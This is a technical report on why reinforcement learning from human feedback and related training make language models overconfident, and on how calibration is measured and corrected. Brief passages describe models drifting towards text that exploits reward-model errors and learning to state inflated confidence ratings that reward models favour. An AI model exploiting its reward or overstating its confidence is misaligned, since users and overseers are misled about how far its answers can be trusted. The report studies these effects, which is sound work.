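# Correcting language model probabilities after RLHF: calibration, abstention and output adjustment

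## What a language model's probabilities are and how calibration is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one piece at a time by drawing from those probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Statisticians were using calibration to assess forecasts by the early 1980s.

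Models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated, but the later training that turns them into assistants tends to make them overconfident. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this pattern as its starting point. Overconfidence matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to make decisions, such as whether a lawyer should check an answer before it goes to a client.

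### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

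If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Programmers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called "logprobs". Some companies do not release logprobs for their models, but *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) notes that a user can often approximate them by sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears.

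The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.60 as the first word of a reply, and "review" a probability of 0.75 after "urgent", the phrase "urgent review" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Long answers get small probabilities even when every token is nearly certain, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, so some researchers correct for length. The probability of a single meaning can also be split among several wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation", which means the same thing, has 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing its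 information might move these to 0.20 and 0.40, which changes the most probable phrase but leaves the probability of the shared meaning at 0.60.

The problem is smaller when the model chooses from a fixed list of options. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels, which excludes any probability the model assigned to other text. For open-ended questions, they let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and look at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

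### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over tokens. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. In an example from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments of web pages, including a note on what kind of calendar year 2009 was.

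Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a question instead of extending it. The frequencies in this text differ from those in ordinary writing because the people who assembled it kept only responses they considered helpful.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any pair of prompt and response a single score. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning,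 according to Lambert.

A reward model is only an approximation to what people want, and the language model can drift towards text that exploits its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure of difference between two distributions on which it rests). In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the aim is to maximise the average of

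r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, often the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets how much drift costs. In practice programmers estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the two models' log probabilities. A token that has gone from 0.3 under the reference model to 0.9 under the new one costs β × log 3, or about 1.1β. The reward usually arrives only once, at the end of the response.

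Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Let a be the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss is −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a increases relative to b, whatever the absolute probability of either response.

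Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in 2024, and DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model in early 2025. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Developers of several reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty to let training move the model further from its starting point.

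Current recipes repeat and mix these stages. Some developers now train ten or more specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one. In this report, a "post-trained model" is any model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training, as opposed to a base model. The rewards apply to single responses and not to a distribution over them, so they do not depend on how well the model's probabilities match frequencies, which is what calibration measures.

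### Three things a probability could describe

Wagner and Abend distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse, using the example of a language model asked about the next toss of a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 60% of the time.

- **How often a text occurs.** People who write about coin tosses may mention heads more often than coins produce them. If 70% of written tosses are heads, a perfect model of text should give "heads" 70%.
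- **How often the model will produce it.** A system whose job is to predict the toss correctly should answer "heads" every time, because that wins more often than any mixture. The right output probability is then 100%.
- **How likely it is to be true.** The coin still lands heads 60% of the time.

The three numbers measure different things, so none of them is a mistake. They match only under special conditions, such as a body of text in which writers report every event accurately and in proportion to how often it happens. Ordinary text doesn't meet that condition. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

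Authors use the word "likelihood" for three different quantities, so readers have to check which one is meant. In Lambert's book it refers to the probability of the training data, in Wagner and Abend to the probability of generating a text, and in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) to the probability of correctness.

Confidence, by contrast, is any number offered as the probability that an answer is correct. It can come from token probabilities, from the share of repeated samples that agree, from the "Yes" and "No" method above, or from a figure that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". A written figure of this kind is called stated or verbalised confidence. Dixon warns that it may be affected by rounding and by habits of following instructions, and that it may differ from the probability computed from the tokens.

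Confidence can refer to the correctness of one sampled answer or to the model's expected accuracy on the question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. If a model's sampled answers to a question are right seven times in ten, its expected accuracy on that question is 0.7. Most research measures the correctness of a single sampled answer.

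### Measuring calibration

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) keeps apart three things that the word "calibration" can cover: the method that produces a confidence score, the procedure that adjusts it afterwards, and how well the resulting scores agree with actual correctness. Calibration in the strict sense is the last of these. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

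P(answer correct, given confidence p) = p

Measuring calibration requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't confirm or refute a probability. Researchers sort the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence. A reliability diagram then plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

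Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between each bin's accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 95%, and 45 of those, or 75%, turn out right. The other 40 answers have a confidence of 65%, and 24 of them, or 60%, are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

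ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

Confidence differs from accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. Both gaps reflect overconfidence, but the ECE alone would not show this because it uses absolute values.

The ECE depends on how the answers are divided into bins. If 38 of the 40 less confident answers in the example were right, the model would be underconfident by 30 percentage points on those answers and overconfident by 20 points on the other 60. The ECE would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. With all 100 answers in a single bin, however, average confidence and accuracy would both be 83%, so the ECE would be zero. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which is reasonable, but other bins could give a different ECE.

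Proper scoring rules avoid bins by scoring each answer separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports s, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on s, and the first is smallest when s = p. A model therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, and a score with this property is called "proper". Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, a model whose answers are right 75% of the time would get its best expected score by reporting 100%.

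The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, so the pretraining loss is a log score on the next token. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score, which never exceeds 1. A wrong answer given with 75% confidence has a log score of 1.4, one at 95% has 3.0, and one at 100% has an infinite score.

Overconfidence can give a model a worse Brier score than it would get by attaching the same confidence to every answer. The model in the original example scores 0.2335. With the same answers, but with 69%, its overall accuracy, attached to each one, it would score 0.2139, which is better even though the user could not tell from those confidences which answers to trust. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidences from 15 leading models and found that several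 had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Scale and ranking

A model's confidence scores can be poorly calibrated and still rank correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of this ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

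The example has 69 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, which form 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58, which is poor.

Replacing each confidence c with g(c) = 0.275 + 0.5c moves the 95% answers to 75% and the 65% answers to 60%. These match their accuracies, so the ECE drops to zero. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the confidences, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order without creating ties. Lowering the confidences further, say to 55% and 50%, would make the model underconfident and raise the ECE again, but the AUROC would still be the same.

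| Measure | Confidences 95% and 65% | Squashed to 75% and 60% | Squashed to 55% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.2335 | 0.2085 | 0.2365 |
| Log score | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

AUROC depends only on how a model's probabilities rank its answers, while calibration depends on the values themselves, so a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Xie and colleagues tested open models on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how an everyday scene continues. The nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.827 and an ECE of 0.016. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a similar AUROC, 0.809, but its ECE was 0.182, more than ten times as large. Qwen3's probabilities are therefore nearly as useful as GLM-4's for deciding which answers to check, even though they are much less well calibrated.

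Selective prediction is the task of deciding which answers to check or withhold. The system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, a 90% threshold gives 60% coverage and 25% selective risk, while answering every question gives 100% coverage and 31% risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is a common measure of how well a system selects which questions to answer.

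When confidences are calibrated, a user can tell the risk from the threshold, since answers at 80% and above will be wrong at most 20% of the time. But Luo, Wu and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection, and two small examples support them. The model that attaches 69% to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidences cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the 69 correct answers instead had a confidence of 52% and the 31 wrong ones 51%, the ECE would be high, at 0.49, yet a threshold between the two values would remove every error. Finding that threshold requires questions with known answers.

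Researchers respond to the miscalibration of post-trained models in different ways. Wagner and Abend argue that these models' token probabilities were never beliefs about the world, and that anyone who wants a probability should have the model state one. Others keep the token probabilities and rescale them, for example by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. Advocates of selective prediction care little about the scale and only need to rank answers by confidence well enough to decide when the system should abstain. Some researchers want to change training and grading to reward models for reporting their uncertainty accurately.

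## How preference training changes the probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, March 2023). The report plots GPT-4's accuracy against its probabilities on part of MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, before and after post-training. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.007. The post-trained model's ECE is 0.074.

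The plots cover all four options of each question, not just the one the model chose. This makes the ECE smaller than it would be if computed from the chosen answers alone. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 90% and is right 80% of the time. The other three options then share 10% of the probability but contain the right answer 20% of the time. The gap is ten percentage points for the chosen option but only five when averaged over all four.

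Newer training methods have similar effects. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. They tested it on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sampling eight answers to each. During training, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end its confidence was nearly the same for every answer. Its accuracy also improved, which can lower the ECE even if the model becomes no better at judging its own answers. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured the error in only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, and found that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

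Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3-8B, so this experiment shows the effect of additional reinforcement learning, not of the whole step from base model to assistant. It is also not entirely clear what the confidence figures measure. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities, but 0.88 would be implausibly high for a solution hundreds of tokens long. The figures may cover only the final answer, or they may be an average per token.

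He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, made a broader comparison, using seven tasks to test Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against chat models built from them. Every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model. The difference in accuracy shrank or reversed as the models got larger, but the difference in calibration remained.

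Some post-trained models assign probabilities so high that they round to 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

If a model reached the lowest possible pretraining loss, its probabilities would equal the true frequencies. No real model does, and one that falls short could in principle be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains why an imperfect model can still be calibrated when it predicts between two possible outcomes, such as right and wrong.

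A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when relabelling its probabilities, for example by changing every 95% to some other number, cannot lower its loss. In the 100-question example from the previous section, the answers with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, so changing 95% to 75% improves any strictly proper score. If every confidence already matches its accuracy, no relabelling can help.

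An approximate version also holds. Suppose no adjustment that changes similar confidences by similar amounts could reduce the average squared error by more than 0.0001. Then a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.01, the square root of 0.0001.

A large neural network could carry out such a relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect ordinary training to have found any gain this easy before it ends. They present this last step as a heuristic and not as a theorem, and they describe two situations in which it fails:

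- **The model is too rigid to relabel its outputs.** Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Suppose that one class of examples is spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some scale, and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 at first, then one half, then 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, so the fitted probabilities are miscalibrated even though they minimise the log score.
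- **The training data are too few.** An earlier generation of image classifiers memorised small datasets. Relabelling would have improved their loss on new images, but not on the training images, so training had no reason to do it. Developers of large language models often go through their data only about once, which keeps the loss on training text close to the loss on new text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a version of the argument for text. Choose a threshold, and let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to A, and d the share of real text that falls in A. Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss changes by

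−d log s + log(1 − m + ms)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is m − d. If the model gives A a probability of 0.80 but only 70% of real text falls in A, the slope is 0.10, and the loss falls as s decreases. The loss is lowest at s = 0.58, where the model's probability for A is exactly 0.70. Any model flexible enough to reproduce this rescaling should therefore finish training with m close to d.

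This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidences. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite the GPT-4 plots as evidence that base models are better calibrated than the argument guarantees.

The argument also implies that a calibrated base model has to make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern to learn. A model that never made such errors would have to depart from the frequencies in its training text. Teaching a model to admit ignorance may therefore require some loss of calibration to those frequencies.

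Base models' calibration also has practical limits. He et al. found that the Llama base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a few solved examples. Without examples, the models gave little probability to starting their reply with an answer letter, and so appeared underconfident. For generated text, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models' uncertainty over their own writing with their log loss on human text. The two should match, but uncertainty per token increases as the models write more, because their errors accumulate. Models with 70 billion parameters accumulate errors at about the same rate as models with half a billion.

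### The optimum of reward minus KL penalty

Reward-based training has a different target. For a single prompt, the objective from the previous section, reward minus KL penalty, is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

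β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π\*, the reference probability times exp(r/β), normalised.

Training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If one response has one more point of reward, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two responses with the same reward keep their original odds. For example, if a checker accepts two solutions to a problem and one is three times as probable as the other under the base model, that ratio should be the same after training.

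Removing the penalty means setting β to zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly, because putting any probability on a lower-reward response reduces the average reward. They list earlier studies of translation, summarisation, storytelling and other tasks in which models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent.

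If several responses share the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them in any way without losing reward. Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in RLVR without a term to preserve variety, every optimum puts all its probability on a single correct solution. Their proof shows only that such an optimum exists, and there are others, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. Any of these optima is enough to cause overconfidence, because a model at one never gives a wrong answer to a training problem and so has no occasion to express doubt.

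Ma and colleagues also explain why this certainty carries over to new problems. A model's logits change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain of its answer to one problem will be nearly certain on similar problems too. But a small change to the problem, such as a different number, can change whether the model's answer is correct.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π\* as Bayesian updating. In a Bayesian update, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then normalises the results. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

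The "evidence" in this reading is the assumption that the model's output is optimal according to the reward function. We can picture a judge who reads responses from the reference model and approves each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The approved responses then follow the distribution π\*. The posterior therefore describes what an approved response looks like, which can differ from what is probably true. If the judge likes tidy formatting, tidy responses become more probable whether or not they are correct.

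The size of β determines how strongly a given reward counts as evidence. π\* would express a justified belief about the answer only if exp(r/β) were proportional to the probability of some real observation under each possible answer. Developers do not choose β to meet this condition, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation gives little guidance on how to set such numbers. They value the KL penalty because it keeps the model's output fluent and varied. The penalty preserves much of the original distribution, but reweighting a calibrated distribution usually makes it uncalibrated.

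### A worked example

The figures in this example are derived from the formula, not measured. Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a question, and that it is calibrated, so that over many such questions the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

**A reward that rises with base probability.** Let the reward for each answer be 1.5β times the logarithm of its base probability. A reward model might behave like this if it scored familiar answers higher. Then exp(r/β) is the base probability to the power 1.5, and multiplying by the base probability gives the power 2.5. In Bayesian terms, this counts the base distribution two and a half times. Normalising gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, so the model is 84% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

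Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 reverses this exactly, because dividing the log probabilities by 2.5 undoes the power of 2.5 and restores the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed the same fixed temperature for one of their models.

Now suppose the reward is 1 for the second answer, because its wording is more pleasant, and 0 for the others, with β = 0.5. The second answer's probability is multiplied by e² = 7.39 before normalisation, and the three probabilities become 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. The model is now 76% confident in an answer that is right only 30% of the time. Changing the temperature can't correct the ranking, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which answer comes first.

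**A reward for being correct.** A perfectly accurate checker can also make the model overconfident. Suppose the model can't tell questions of this kind apart, so it has to use the same three probabilities for all of them. The checker gives 1 point for a correct answer, so the average rewards for the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.75, 0.21 and 0.05. With β = 0.1, the first answer would get 0.97, and without a penalty it would get 1. Giving the most probable answer a higher probability than its chance of being correct increases the average reward, as always predicting "heads" would for the biased coin in the previous section.

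| Reward | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Temperature that restores the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Not needed |
| 1.5β × log base probability | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 | None, but the order is unchanged |
| 1 for the second answer's style, β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 | None, and the order has changed |

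With the accurate checker, a temperature of 1.87 would restore the odds between the first and second answers, but the odds between the second and third would need 1.36. One temperature restores the base distribution exactly only if the reward is a constant plus b times the base model's log probability, for some fixed b. That temperature is 1 + b/β. For the same temperature to work on all questions, b must also be the same for all of them.

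Real rewards presumably combine all three kinds. How much of the original order survives is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.

### Distortions from the training algorithm

The formula for π\* assumes that the algorithm actually optimises the stated objective. Some algorithms add distortions of their own.

DPO's loss comes from the same formula, so its ideal solution is the same. The loss depends on a − b, where a is the preferred response's gain in log probability and b is the rejected response's. If annotators prefer the first of two responses in 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when β(a − b) = log 3. With β = 0.1, the odds of the first response over the second then rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which can make the first nearly certain to be chosen over the second even though annotators preferred the second in a quarter of comparisons.

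Preference datasets often contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the recorded preference is 100%. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, however wide it already is. Xie and colleagues argue that this pressure makes models overconfident. DPO does not always raise the probability of the preferred response, because the gap can also widen when both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses that no annotator compared.

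**Policy-gradient methods.** GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, both use "advantages", which measure how much better a response scored than the model's responses usually do. They make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Xie and colleagues argue that even a slight advantage leads to near certainty if the algorithm applies it often enough. This is the collapse onto the best response, one step at a time. It assumes a weak or absent KL penalty, since a substantial penalty would stop the process at π\*.

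**Dividing by the standard deviation.** GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. To estimate a response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from that response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division alone can make a model overconfident.

In these experiments, the model's only task is to state the probability of an event. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper score. The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers, and a minimal model that could choose any percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, the model stated 1% for every category with a true "yes" rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a rate above 50%.

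In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a given cell trait. Bereket and Leskovec took the outcomes from real laboratory data and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training. They compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO (which compares each response with the average of the others in its group), and a version of GRPO without the division.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
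|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four methods had nearly the same accuracy when Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50% as a "yes", so accuracy alone would not have shown the problem.

Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 95%. Under the log score, the 95% prediction scores 0.17 more than the other when the event happens and 1.39 less when it doesn't. On average it does worse by 0.14, so the algorithm should favour the 80% prediction. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever its size. The 95% prediction then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and GRPO makes it more probable. The division removes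 the heavy penalty for confident mistakes that makes the log score proper.

As the model's predictions become more extreme, their scores vary more widely when the unlikely outcome occurs. The division then shrinks the penalty further, which lets the predictions become even more extreme.

The experiments concern stated probabilities of uncertain events, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary RLVR. On a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, the division multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number. This changes how much weight each problem gets, but it can't give an incorrect response a higher advantage than a correct one. The division therefore doesn't explain the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence, but an objective that rewards only correctness is enough to explain it. The good results of PPO and RLOO also show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage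 calibration if the reward is a proper scoring rule.

### Confident wording and answer formats

The reward model is another source of error, especially in the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLHF or DPO on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. The models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide range of ratings, while the RLHF and DPO models gave mostly high ones.

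Leng and colleagues suspected the reward models were responsible. To test this, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset where one response in each pair is known to be better. They attached a random confidence rating to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which version the reward model scored higher. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO training, and Tulu-2-DPO, a model trained with DPO that can also serve as a reward model.

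| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better response preferred, no ratings attached | 92% | 75% |
| High rating preferred, both copies of the better response | 97% | 60% |
| High rating preferred, both copies of the worse response | 87% | 59% |
| Better response preferred when it has the low rating and the worse one the high rating | 41% | 64% |

A good reward model should score a bad answer higher with a low confidence rating than with a high one. ArmoRM did the opposite for 2,598 of 2,972 bad answers, and a high confidence rating was often enough to make it choose the worse response. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO, so the strength of the bias evidently depends on the reward model.

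Typical preference data contain few explicit confidence ratings, so the test shows only how reward models react to unfamiliar text. The same reaction would still affect training whenever a developer asked the model for ratings and scored the responses with such a reward model. Like the pleasant style in the worked example, a high rating would earn a bonus unrelated to the truth, and the model would learn to write "9" where "6" would be accurate.

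He and colleagues found a different cause in the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. A model faces two kinds of uncertainty when it answers such a question. It may be unsure which option is correct, and it may be unsure how to begin the reply, for example with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". The probability of a response is the product of the two:

P(response) = P(format) × P(answer, given the format)

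Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of starting with an opening bracket and, once it has, a 60% chance of continuing with "A". The probability of "(A" is then 0.12, which is low mostly because the model rarely uses this format, not because it strongly doubts the answer. Ideal training would raise the 20% to nearly 100% and leave the 60% unchanged. Solved examples in the prompt have roughly this effect on base models. Ordinary post-training raises both numbers, because it trains on responses that are both correctly formatted and correct, and the loss doesn't distinguish between these qualities.

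To test the explanation, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a simple task, judging whether two questions are duplicates. They trained one version only on the opening bracket, another only on the answer letter, and a third on both. They tested all three on MMLU. The version trained on the bracket alone learned the format, and its accuracy, confidence and ECE stayed close to those of the base model when given solved examples. The other two became overconfident.

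This is good evidence that the answer tokens caused the overconfidence, because the three versions used the same data and differed only in which tokens counted. The experiment is a proof of concept, as He and colleagues say. Nobody knows how to separate format from content in an open-ended answer, where the choice of words expresses both.

The experiment also shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model overconfident, even though it uses the same proper score as pretraining. Each training question has a single correct letter, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that letter a probability of 100%, and a small dataset does little to keep a large model's probabilities below that. Image classifiers that memorised their training data had a similar problem. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning improved the calibration of an overconfident Qwen3-4B. The results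 may differ because Xie and colleagues tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on, whereas He and colleagues tested on an unrelated task.

### How far real training goes

In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum π\*, because developers seldom train until the model stops changing, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note. Since training starts from the reference model, stopping early tends to keep the result close to it, even without an explicit KL penalty. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Korbak and colleagues mention that during RLHF at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a pattern their theory doesn't explain.

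The probabilities also depend on which responses are sampled during training. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from responses the model has sampled, so a correct but rare response may never be sampled and rewarded. Common responses then gain more probability than the formula predicts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate the role of the KL penalty with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, where actions in two separate regions earn the same reward. GRPO with the penalty kept probability in both regions.

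With a newer method, self-distillation with sampled demonstrations, the model collapsed onto the region that the starting model slightly favoured, whatever the strength of the penalty. A copy of the model receives a correct solution and scores the model's own attempts token by token. Attempts that resemble the solution get better scores, and since common solutions are the most likely to serve as demonstrations, common attempts benefit most. The optimum itself can therefore be sharper than the starting distribution, even among correct responses. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured the variety of the responses, not their calibration, but if a model concentrates on one approach, its answers will also agree more often when a user samples several to gauge its confidence.

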